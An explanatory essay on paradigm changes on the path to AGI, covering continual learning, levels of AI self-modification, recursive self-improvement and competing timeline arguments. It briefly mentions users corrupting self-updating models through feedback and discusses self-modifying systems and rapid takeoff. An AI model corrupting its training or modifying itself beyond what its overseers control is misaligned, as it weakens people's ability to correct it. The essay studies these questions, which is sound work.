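# Paradigm shifts on the path to AGI, and whether a modest change could soon produce AI systems that modify themselves

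## What counts as a paradigm change and as self-modification

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The leading AI companies are trying to build one out of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then adjust to follow instructions, reason and act. Some researchers expect that continuing this work will produce AGI. Others expect that AGI will need a paradigm change, meaning a change in the basic way that people build AI systems or that those systems learn. One often-discussed candidate is a model that keeps learning while people use it, which today's models mostly don't do. Such a model would also be modifying itself.

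### How an LLM learns, and when it stops

A neural network is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training sets. They determine what the network does, and they start out random. In pretraining, a program feeds the network passages from a huge collection of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Each step is

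θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L (the loss) is a number that is high when the network gave the real text a low probability, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Pretraining is this step repeated an enormous number of times. Grammar, facts and a good deal of skill end up in the weights because they all help to predict text.

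Post-training then adjusts the same weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with a program. The model attempts maths or coding problems, the program checks the results, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described this method as the major new stage of 2025. He added that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations, without anyone specifying them.

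Even so, post-training seems to rely heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) reports that 1,000 carefully chosen worked examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a competitive reasoning model. Yang argues that no model could learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

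After post-training, the company releases the model and its weights stop changing. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary language model as "trained once and frozen". If a user tells a frozen model that it did a good job, its weights stay the same. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, gives some practical reasons for keeping models frozen. Malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every piece of feedback, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training. The drawback is that a frozen model gains new knowledge only when the developer retrains it on the old material along with the new, which is slow and expensive.

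### Catastrophic forgetting

The network loses earlier knowledge because of the update rule above. The training program computes ∇L from the text it is currently feeding the network, and no term in the formula protects what the network learned earlier. Because all the knowledge is stored in the same weights, many training steps on Portuguese contract law will also change weights that stored organic chemistry, and the network will get worse at chemistry. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Yang traces its study to papers on small networks by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990.

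Pretraining avoids the problem by shuffling the data. Each step uses a random batch from the whole collection, so law and chemistry are mixed throughout training and every step is a compromise between them. The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters, in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, calls this training "offline" (it happens in a separate phase before use) and "out of sequence" (the samples arrive in random order). People learn online and in sequence, in one unbroken episode from birth to death, and use memories of what has just happened to predict what comes next. The post slightly overstates the difference when it claims that LLMs cannot use past inputs to predict future ones, since they do so within a single passage. They lack continuity from one passage to the next.

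Continual learning in a machine means gaining new knowledge and skills in sequence, during use, without losing old ones. Brains do this partly by dividing the work between two regions, according to the Transformer article. The hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex adjusts slowly, more like an artificial network.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data in with the new, penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or adding new parts to the network. A popular method called low-rank adaptation leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, which works well for small updates but poorly for large new skills. It isn't clear whether making the network larger helps. Yang lists larger networks among the things that reduce forgetting, while Transformer mentions some evidence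 that larger LLMs forget more.

### Where the word "paradigm" comes from

The term "paradigm change" comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* (2004), Kuhn thought that a mature science spends most of its time on "normal science", solving puzzles with theories and tools that everyone in the field accepts. If enough troublesome puzzles resist solution, the field loses confidence, and this crisis can end in a revolution that replaces the old framework. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, an admired piece of work that others copy, like Newton's *Principia*. In the broad sense, it is everything the community shares, including its theories, instruments and values. The word was ambiguous from the start, and a Routledge introduction to the book distinguishes three senses in all.

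Writers on AI use "paradigm" even more loosely. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar uses it in a "generic sense" to mean the theories and methods a community accepts. He identifies four paradigms since the mid-1960s: expert systems built from hand-written rules, machine learning, deep learning, and today's general-purpose pretrained models. By that count, a paradigm lasts a decade or more. Fan and colleagues call their new procedure for editing an existing LLM "a new paradigm". Two people can therefore agree that AGI needs a new paradigm but have very different amounts of change in mind.

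### How deep a change goes

Scott Alexander proposes a way to measure the depth of a paradigm change in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He lists the landmarks that led to current LLMs and treats them as an evolutionary tree. How deep a change a proposed method would be then depends on the latest ancestor it would share with LLMs.

| Date | Landmark | What it added |
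|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Simple connected units with adjustable connections |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Several layers of units between input and output |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, with far more data and computing power |
| 2017 | Transformer, LLM | A network design that relates the tokens of a passage to one another |
| 2022 | RLHF, chatbots | Training on human ratings, which made text predictors into assistants |
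| 2024 | Chain of thought, test-time compute | Written reasoning before the answer, with more computation per question |

All of today's chatbots share a very recent ancestor. World models would branch off earlier. These are networks that learn, often from video, to predict how an environment will develop. Yann LeCun, their best-known advocate, thinks the first AGIs may well use deep learning but won't be LLMs, which puts the split between 2010 and 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LLMs, expects a combination of deep learning with something else, so only part of his AGI would belong to this family tree. Brain-like algorithms would branch off earlier still. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes envisions an AGI that learns roughly as the brain does, which might share little with an LLM beyond being a neural network. Alexander thinks at least that much shared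 ancestry is very likely, because the brain is itself a neural network.

Continual learning is harder to place, because the name describes an ability that different methods could produce. A developer could add it to an existing LLM without changing any of the landmarks in the table. In the post, testingthewaters expects it to come instead from a small new model that isn't adapted from a pretrained transformer. That would be a deeper change, though how much deeper depends on whether the new model is still built from transformer parts.

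A shallow change keeps large pretrained networks as the base and alters how or when they learn, while a deep change replaces the learning algorithm or the kind of network. Many proposals fall between the two. Alexander's tree has a limitation here, because branches of a family tree of species rarely rejoin, whereas AI methods often merge. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* makes this point about the deepest proposal, a brain-like algorithm. The commenter suggests that even this algorithm could use something like 10^26 arithmetic operations to imitate good human data, much as LLMs do, and that developers might combine it with LLMs.

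The depth of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was a very shallow change, because it altered neither the transformer nor pretraining, but Karpathy credits it with most of LLMs' capability progress in 2025.

### Five levels of self-modification

A system modifies itself when it makes a lasting change to its own memory, code or weights that alters its later behaviour. It helps to separate five levels of self-modification, based on what the system changes.

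1. **Using the current context.** An LLM can pick up a new task from instructions and examples in its input, with no change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in-context learning in 2020. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could later take in about 2 million tokens at once, or roughly 25 novels. Whatever the model picks up this way is gone when the context is, so this level is really the baseline and falls short of the definition.
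2. **Writing to external memory.** Anthropic's assistant Claude stores information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. The notes last, while the model that reads them stays the same.
3. **Rewriting the harness.** The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and code around a model that turns it into an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) lists among earlier self-modifying systems, rewrites its own code and leaves the underlying LLM alone.
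4. **Updating the weights in use.** Google's Titans design, from December 2024, runs a small memory module next to a frozen core model, and the module adjusts its own weights whenever something surprising comes in. This is a form of test-time training, in which some weights change in response to the input at hand.
5. **Designing the training of a successor.** Yang built a system in which an LLM proposes research ideas, a program turns them into code and runs the experiments, and the results guide the next round of proposals. The aim is a better training method, so the benefit goes to whichever model someone trains with it.

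Some systems belong to two levels. SEAL, which The Rio Times also describes, writes its own training data and then trains on it, so it both updates its weights and makes some of the choices a training designer would make.

Researchers also draw the line in different places. Yang calls an AI system continually self-improving only if it meets three conditions: it keeps adding knowledge to its weights without catastrophic forgetting, it generates its own training signal and gains more from it than existing human data can provide, and it chooses its own learning algorithm. A system that only kept notes and rewrote its own tools would fail the first condition, however much better it got at its job. This definition may be too strict for someone who cares mainly about what a system can do after a month of work, but it does distinguish a system that has learned something from one that looks it up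 in its notes.

### Why self-modification is not yet recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement makes a system better at producing its next improvement. Most self-modification doesn't do this. An assistant that records a user's preferred date format has changed itself and will behave differently in later conversations, but it is no better at changing itself.

A larger gain can also fail to lead to further gains. Fan and colleagues report that an LLM improved its mathematics by editing its weights, but each editing session started from the original weights, so the improved model never made the next edit. According to *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), this is typical. LLMs now help produce training data, training recipes and harnesses, but the improved model rarely goes on to improve its own weights.

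Closing that loop would not determine how large the gains are. If a system's first change to itself adds 8 points on some test, and each later change adds half as much as the one before, the total will never reach 16 points, even if the loop runs forever. If each change instead adds a little more than the last, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it, such as a shortage of computing power or the test's maximum score. Both systems keep modifying themselves, but only in the second does each improvement raise the ability to improve faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

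The positions in this debate therefore divide over three questions, and a yes to one doesn't commit anyone to a yes on the others.

- **Does a change arrive soon?** This depends on how deep a change people have in mind, since a developer can try a new way of updating an LLM far more quickly than a field can develop a new learning algorithm.
- **Is it enough for AGI?** A model might learn continually and still lack some other ability that people's work requires. Definitions matter a lot here. The post by testingthewaters makes continuous learning part of what "AGI" means, so that a frozen model fails however capable it is. Someone who counts only the work a system gets done could accept a frozen model with a good memory.
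- **Do its gains compound?** A model could learn each new job as well as a person does, and reach AGI that way, without getting any better at AI research. Gains might also compound in a narrow area such as writing code, in a system that is well short of AGI.

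## The case that present methods need at most one or two changes

Some people expect AI companies to reach AGI with the methods they already use. Others think LLMs still lack something, most likely the ability to learn on the job, and expect one or two shallow changes to add it within a few years. Both groups expect AGI fairly soon and from roughly the same companies. They disagree about whether a model with frozen weights can learn enough from its context to do a person's job.

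### The scaling bet

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, host Dwarkesh Patel explains why AI companies think present methods are enough, though he doubts it himself. The companies are betting on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards at a very large scale. They build thousands of environments, such as a code repository with a missing feature, and train models on millions of tasks that a program can check. To do well on all of them, a model has to pick up habits that help almost everywhere, like working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model with those habits could then learn an unfamiliar job after it starts, from the documents, instructions and corrections in its context.

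An obvious objection is that LLMs are very inefficient learners. Patel estimates that during training they learn from examples about a millionth as efficiently as people do. Supporters of the bet reply that a company pays for training only once. Suppose (with invented numbers) that training costs $1 billion and people then hold 10 billion sessions with the model. Training then adds 10 cents to the cost of each session, whereas educating a person for twenty years produces only one worker. On this view, the important measure is how quickly the finished model learns within a session, and that has been improving as companies do more reinforcement learning.

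Supporters also point out that researchers in natural language processing once had a list of "fundamental" problems, many of which disappeared when companies put enough computing power into LLMs. They expect the lack of continual learning to disappear in the same way. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in an article in Transformer, thinks that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". In the same article, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more modest claim that LLMs stuck near their current level, with no continual learning, would still have a transformational impact. That could be true even if such models never reach AGI.

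### One or two missing steps

In a written debate with Tsvi in mid-2025, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued for short timelines. He argues that each new training method has raised the limit on what LLMs can do. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write down in large quantities. Training on human ratings raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, since people can judge many things they couldn't produce. Training on verifiable rewards raised it again, to whatever a program can test.

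The last two changes came with ChatGPT in November 2022 and OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, a rate of about one every two years. Demski expects AI assistants to speed up the search for new methods eventually, but he thinks people will find only one or two more before that happens. He therefore concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI research assistants rapidly improve AI, can happen before 2030 only if assistants become capable of major innovation through "just one or two major shifts in training technique", or through scaling alone before the money for larger training runs gives out around 2028. He puts the probability of such an explosion at about 30%, down from 50%.

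Demski gives no more than a 10% chance that scaling alone would produce AI that does almost everything better than people by July 2030. He uses an estimate by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI timelines and computing power, that the computing power of a leading training system grows about 3.55-fold a year. At that rate, training runs would become 568 times larger between July 2025 and July 2030. Demski expects in-context learning in particular to improve a little through scale and much more through deliberate innovation.

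Someone at the debate objected that fixing one shortcoming of LLMs will only reveal another. Demski replied that capabilities researchers can fail as often as they like and try again. He added that they only need to fix the shortcomings that stop an LLM from helping with AI research, because the LLM can then help fix the rest.

This is a reasonable answer to the whack-a-mole objection, but it doesn't establish how much is left to fix. Two changes that took two years each are a short record, and they are evidence only about the speed of progress. Tsvi makes a similar point by comparing AGI to the first bridge. A bridge is much more likely if people are trying to build one, but anyone who predicts that they will finish within a few years should be able to point to a proof of concept for the core elements.

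Two people at Anthropic have been more specific about what is missing and when it will arrive. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher there, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, a forecast checked in a later section. Both men can see unpublished experiments, so their opinions deserve some weight. But they also work for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress, and outsiders could only guess what evidence Amodei meant. Two months before Amodei's remark, Patel had written that continual learning was a major bottleneck that companies wouldn't overcome in the next few years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed that it was a bottleneck.

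Nesov thinks that companies may only need to automate what their staff already do by hand when an LLM fails at a task they care about, which is to create suitable training problems and train the model on them. This usually fixes the failure. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which persuaded Nesov that the method works even when the feedback is informal and no program can check the answers. If a system could adapt itself to a particular job as well as an AI company can adapt it by hand, Nesov says it would potentially have a "takeoff-level capability", meaning one that could start a rapid climb past human ability. The system could apply the procedure to anything it failed at, including the steps of the procedure itself.

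Nesov nevertheless doubts that continual learning alone will produce AGI, because a much weaker ability could go by the same name. In Nesov's account, pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep ability in skills that developers choose in advance. A model with the weaker form of continual learning could spend three months at a law firm and learn its clients, templates and partners' preferences. That would make it much more useful to the firm, and some people might well lose their jobs. But if the model wasn't already good at negotiating, Anthropic or OpenAI might still have to build a training course to teach it. Nesov thinks adding this weaker form to models in 2026–2028 wouldn't produce AGI in those years unless it was coming then anyway. A company could therefore fulfil Douglas's prediction without getting much closer to AGI.

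### Can a long context replace changes to the weights?

People often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become net productive. If everything the employee learned in that time could fit into a model's context, the model might not need to change its weights. Patel lists this among the arguments that supporters of the scaling bet would make.

A rough calculation suggests that context windows would need to grow about tenfold to hold what a person reads or hears in 125 working days. At 150 words a minute for eight hours, a person takes in 72,000 words a day, or around 96,000 tokens, which adds up to 12 million tokens over that period. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that Muse Ember, which Meta introduced in November as its smallest model, has a 1-million-token context. That would hold about ten working days. The 2 million tokens of Google's older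 Gemini 1.5 Pro would hold about a month. Video would fill the space much faster, and removing repetition would make it last longer.

Reading that much text isn't prohibitively expensive. Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens, so a model at that price could read all 12 million for $1.20, if they fit in its context window. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI #188*, gives a price of $2 per million for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, which would bring the total to $24. An agent needs the text again at each step, but it can store and reuse most of the calculation.

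A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a context ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Demski expects companies to move to mixed designs that avoid much of this computation. He also thinks longer contexts will make agents noticeably better at long tasks. When Claude played Pokémon, for example, it had to keep summarising its context to free up space, and it got stuck in loops that were no longer visible in its history.

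A model also has to make good use of a long context, and performance tends to fall as the context grows. Amodei told Patel that this can happen when a company trains a model at a short context length and then lets people use it at a longer one. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The evidence is thin, because Amodei was describing a mismatch that a company could reduce by training on longer inputs. But how far skills carry over matters a good deal, because a model that needs to practise on six-month jobs before it can do them will be very expensive to train.

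Patel's other objection is that whatever a model learns in its context disappears when the session ends. This is less serious for a single job than he suggests, because a company could keep the session open indefinitely or save a copy of it. It is a bigger problem across many jobs. Suppose a million copies each spend six months at a different firm. Together they would have 12 trillion tokens of experience, far too much for any one context. Changing the weights would compress all of it into a model of fixed size, and Patel thinks that compression also helps people generalise from what they learn.

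Without continual learning, companies waste a lot of information. Patel says that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models, even though the lab could learn from it what users need and which mistakes its models make. Supporters of the scaling bet could answer that companies can collect records of this use, where customers allow it, and train the next release on them. That would provide some of the benefit without continual learning, but users would have to wait for each release, and staff would still decide what the model learned.

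Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, co-founders of the AI memory start-up Engram, take a middle position in Sequoia Capital's programme *Memory and Continual Learning*. Biderman says notes are valuable and nobody should discard them, but people also carry some trace of earlier work into the next day. The two recommend applying the training methods that labs use for maths and code to an ordinary company's internal material, which would benefit Engram if businesses followed the advice.

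One method for moving knowledge from the context into the weights is on-policy self-distillation. It uses the same model as both student and teacher, and the teacher gets extra information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* describes how it works for reasoning problems. First the student attempts a problem x without help and produces an answer ŷ. Then a program goes through that answer token by token and calculates which next tokens the model considers likely, once without the extra information c and once with it. Training changes the weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common way to measure the gap is

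L(θ) = Σₙ KL( p_θ(· | x, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_θ(· | x, c, ŷ_<n) )

where ŷ_<n is the part of the answer before token n, and KL is a number that is zero when two sets of probabilities match and rises as they move apart. During each update, the program treats the teacher's probabilities as a fixed target. If c is a user's correction, the aim is for the model to behave afterwards as though it still had the correction in front of it.

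This makes the two positions less opposed than they look. The teacher is better than the student only if the model can make good use of c in its context, so progress in in-context learning should also improve this kind of weight update. A company that first focused on long contexts might therefore end up with a good way to replace them with weight updates.

In a March 2026 talk, *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, Jonas Hübotter called self-distillation a new learning paradigm that enables continual learning from arbitrary data. By the previous section's measure of depth, it's a shallow change, because it leaves the transformer and its pretraining as they are. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that applying it to models that already reason well requires attention to the training signal on individual tokens,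 especially where the model corrects itself or takes a reasoning step. One possible reason is that a teacher model that has already seen the solution doesn't need to double-check its work, so a student trained to copy it could lose the habit of checking.

### Why tasks also need to be repeatable

Patel's main reply to the scaling bet is that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable by a program. A task is grindable if a company can run it many times in parallel from an identical starting point. Reinforcement learning depends on this because it learns by comparing attempts. If a model succeeds at a coding task once in 1,000 tries, a company that runs 1,000 copies has a 63% chance of at least one success, which it can compare with the failures to find out what worked. A company that can try only once has a 0.1% chance, and even if it succeeds, it won't know why because it has no failures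 to compare.

Patel's example is computer use, where an AI operates ordinary websites and programs. It is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was filed, so computer use should have improved about as fast as coding. In June 2026 Patel thought it was well behind. He blamed this partly on the tasks being hard to repeat, since Amazon will detect and block a thousand bots that practise on its checkout page. Companies can build copies of popular websites, but at the time this took a lot of human labour.

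The example has some weaknesses as evidence about repeatability. Patel himself mentions two other reasons for slow progress: models see much less high-quality visual material than text during pretraining, and video uses up their context quickly. He also expected the problem to go away soon, once AI could write accurate copies of websites by itself.

By November 2026, computer use had become part of several consumer products. OpenAI's dots, always-on assistants in ChatGPT, can click through an app's interface on a second computer and report where it breaks, according to ETV Bharat. Meta offers an agent called Muse for booking event tickets, tracking expenses and auditing subscriptions. These descriptions come from the companies and don't include success rates, so they don't show how reliable the agents are. But they make it harder to cite computer use as something LLMs can barely do.

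That doesn't weaken Patel's wider argument much. OpenAI's own examples for dots were testing an app, reproducing a bug and checking an interface, all of which a company can reset and repeat. Muse's errands are closer to the tasks Patel had in mind, but a company could practise those on copies too. He is more worried about work that nobody can copy, such as starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The results can take months or years, and the world will have changed by the time anyone tries again. A model would have to learn such work from very few examples, which is what LLMs are worst at during training.

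The scaling bet can still succeed if skills from repeatable tasks carry over to these other tasks. Patel treats this as an open question. He asks whether a model trained on a trillion dollars' worth of environments could have helped Lyndon Johnson run a better 1948 Senate campaign than he could have run alone, but nobody has tried a similar test.

Some evidence from programming suggests that being able to check the work matters at least as much as repetition. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software engineering tasks if the results are easy and cheap to check. Easy checking helps because the company can train the AI on such tasks, and because the AI can test its own work and keep fixing it until it passes. Redwood sees a large gap between these tasks and ones that the company can check during training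 but the AI can't easily check for itself. If that is right, success on huge programming projects is weaker evidence than it seems that AI could do a job where a worker only finds out much later whether a decision was good.

Researchers who build these models seem to take the possibility seriously without expecting it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them in September what technical obstacle would most likely explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra answered that AI might excel at anything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never close the gap between simulation and reality, while continual learning also remained unsolved. He thought this was unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, an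 OpenAI co-founder, agreed about the scenario and added that every new model impresses people for about a month and then starts to feel dumb.

### What companies have released since September 2026

The most prominent recent launches add longer-running agents. OpenAI introduced dots around the beginning of October, based on its GPT-6 Astra model, and thezvi describes them as always on. An assistant can run all day without learning anything lasting, though, and neither this description nor OpenAI's November update about connecting several computers involves a change to the model's weights. Anthropic's main announcement in this area concerned AI's role in research, where Claude now leads 26% of the company's model development under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026)

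Smaller companies have gone further with learning on the job. Inc. Russia reported in November that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, had opened its training platform to the public. A customer chooses a model with openly available weights and connects the platform to the applications its staff use. The platform collects data on the model's performance and retrains it automatically. The legal AI company Harvey and the financial AI company Rogo use it to teach models the details of contract analysis and business valuation. Trajectory has raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, and its competitors include Thinking Machines, where Schulman is chief scientist.

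Trajectory's founders compare today's models to brilliant graduate students in their first job, in an economy that pays more for thirty years of experience. They acknowledge that their approach resembles recursive self-improvement but insist on keeping people in control of the training. Trajectory sells roughly what Patel says is missing, which is models that learn from real use by updating their weights. Its approach is still closer to Nesov's weaker form of continual learning, because each customer improves a model for its own specialised work and people still supervise what the model learns.

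## The case that a different learning algorithm could arrive suddenly

All the proposals so far start from an LLM. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 post, he predicts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a deep change, a new learning algorithm that works roughly like the brain's. He thinks a small group with cheap hardware could take this algorithm from looking irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less.

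In the post, Byrnes defends a series of claims about the algorithm that would replace LLMs. He presents his view of LLMs themselves as a belief, without arguing for it.

### Byrnes's argument step by step

Byrnes starts with the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It has around 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells, and he thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random, as an LLM's weights do. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and their simulations of it have no practical uses.

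Next, Byrnes claims that LLMs lack this core. He sets a high bar for AGI, which should be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He thinks developers compensate for what LLMs lack with enormous amounts of computing power and labour. A person learns to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project to adapt their brain. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to learn every job this way.

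If the brain's algorithm is so much better, it should also need much less training. Byrnes guesses that the new method will need a thousandth of the computation companies used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10^22. One commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost around $13,000. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it once the method was known.

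In the last and most unusual step of his argument, Byrnes expects that once the new method does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid LLM progress, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. LLMs quickly became useful by imitating human text, but it's less clear how to take them beyond what people already know. Byrnes compares the new method to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work in building such a program goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and it takes very little more to get far above the best humans. Because capable LLMs would already be common, the new method would attract little attention until it could do something they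 couldn't. By then, Byrnes thinks, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He puts the time between the two points at zero to two years, and at the low end a single training run could pass both.

Recursive self-improvement plays almost no part in this. Byrnes explains why with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

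A system's rate of improvement is optimisation power, the effort and skill put into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how strongly it resists improvement. People who expect LLMs to improve explosively usually think that AI systems doing AI research will greatly increase optimisation power. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low after the change of method, so ordinary human effort will be enough, and AI that can do excellent AI research would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

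### Sudden doesn't mean soon

Byrnes estimates that this will happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050, but adds that nobody really knows. He doubts researchers will get there in under five years, given where they are now. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect nothing dramatic until the 2040s. By his argument, even a long wait wouldn't bring much warning, so he wants safety research on brain-like AGI to start while the method still looks irrelevant.

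Some commenters thought even his range was too early. One argued that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone has very short timelines. If LLMs turn out to be a dead end, this commenter said, neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, and there is no special reason to expect it in the next ten years. Another commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if LLM progress stalls, partly because researchers can now run many experiments with as much computing power as a brain uses in a lifetime.

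### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a worse version of the new method would come first. An algorithm like the brain's but 1,000 times less efficient could still match top human experts on a big enough cluster of chips, and LLM companies already have big clusters. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone with far more hardware will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

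He also doesn't think a simple core implies a short development time. The core of a modern LLM is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, but getting to today's models still took years of research. In a response he added to the post in July 2026, Byrnes says he thinks people overstate the improvements made over those years, and that the real ones mostly come from LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

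Greenblatt also thinks that mixing the new method with LLMs, or with imitation of human data, would make early versions useful sooner and spread the progress out. Byrnes answers with an example. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. Predicting what Bob would say is useful to her, but a module in her brain that made her repeat whatever he said in the same situation would probably get in the way of her learning.

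Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument here. As he points out, developers only need to find some use for human data, not to copy the brain faithfully. But Byrnes can also argue that if the mixed system is no better than an LLM, it hasn't reached the point from which he starts counting his 30 person-years.

They also disagree about games. Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. He expects AI at the level of top human experts to improve more slowly, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, going from the level of the best human to three standard deviations above it would take about 300 times more computing power.

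Byrnes replied that LLMs are like the older Go programs, which were decent but stuck below the best players, and that the new method would be like AlphaGo and its successors, which surpassed those players. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison doesn't fit Byrnes's scenario very well, because it suggests that LLMs will first automate a large part of human work and that the new method will then overtake people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. Events since then look somewhat more like Greenblatt's version. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain an ordinary research tool, like a programming library, which is hard to reconcile with the share of model development that Claude now leads at Anthropic. That share is the company's own estimate, though, and it doesn't rule out a sudden change of method later.

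### Where the disagreement lies

Most of this dispute is about the fourth step, especially what a half-finished version of the new algorithm could do. If it could do valuable work that LLMs can't, people would notice it, invest in it and spend years improving it. If it could do nothing special until the last component was added, Byrnes's short gap would be plausible.

Another commenter argued for the gradual view. Evolution works by small steps, so each of the brain's innovations must have been useful by itself when it appeared. There might be 20 of them, in which case AI researchers could find a few, build a mediocre AGI and then need a long time to find the rest. Someone else replied that the order of discovery matters. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may find that it doesn't run until the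 last part is in.

Another weakness of the argument from evolution is that a company with access to LLMs wouldn't necessarily pay for an innovation that helped a rat find food. On the other hand, Byrnes doesn't derive his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. He reaches it mainly because he can't think of anything that would hold up progress for longer, and people often fail to foresee what will delay a project.

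Critics also dispute the first step. One commenter cited Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale. If so, the cortex might run something fairly close to methods that researchers already have.

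### A forecast with a deadline

It is hard to test Byrnes's argument in advance, because it predicts that the new method will look unimpressive until shortly before it matters. But in July 2025 the blogger testingthewaters made a forecast that people could check. The author also took the brain as proof that much more efficient learning is possible, and thought that researchers working on small models that learn online were already close to achieving it. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* gave about a 75% chance that someone would release a model before 1 February 2026 that met four conditions:

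- It would not adapt a pretrained transformer or learn from the outputs of a larger pretrained model.
- It would come from this line of research, or at least take inspiration from it.
- It would be at least as good with language as GPT-4.
- It would have 10 to 100 times fewer parameters (weights) than GPT-4, or fewer still.

The author also expected the model to learn constantly, which would give it practically no context limit, but the formal conditions counted continuous learning only as a bonus. The size condition was easier to meet than it sounds, and the hard part was to match the original GPT-4 with a new kind of model. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, and a commenter pointed out that ordinary open models with about 70 billion were already roughly as good as the original.

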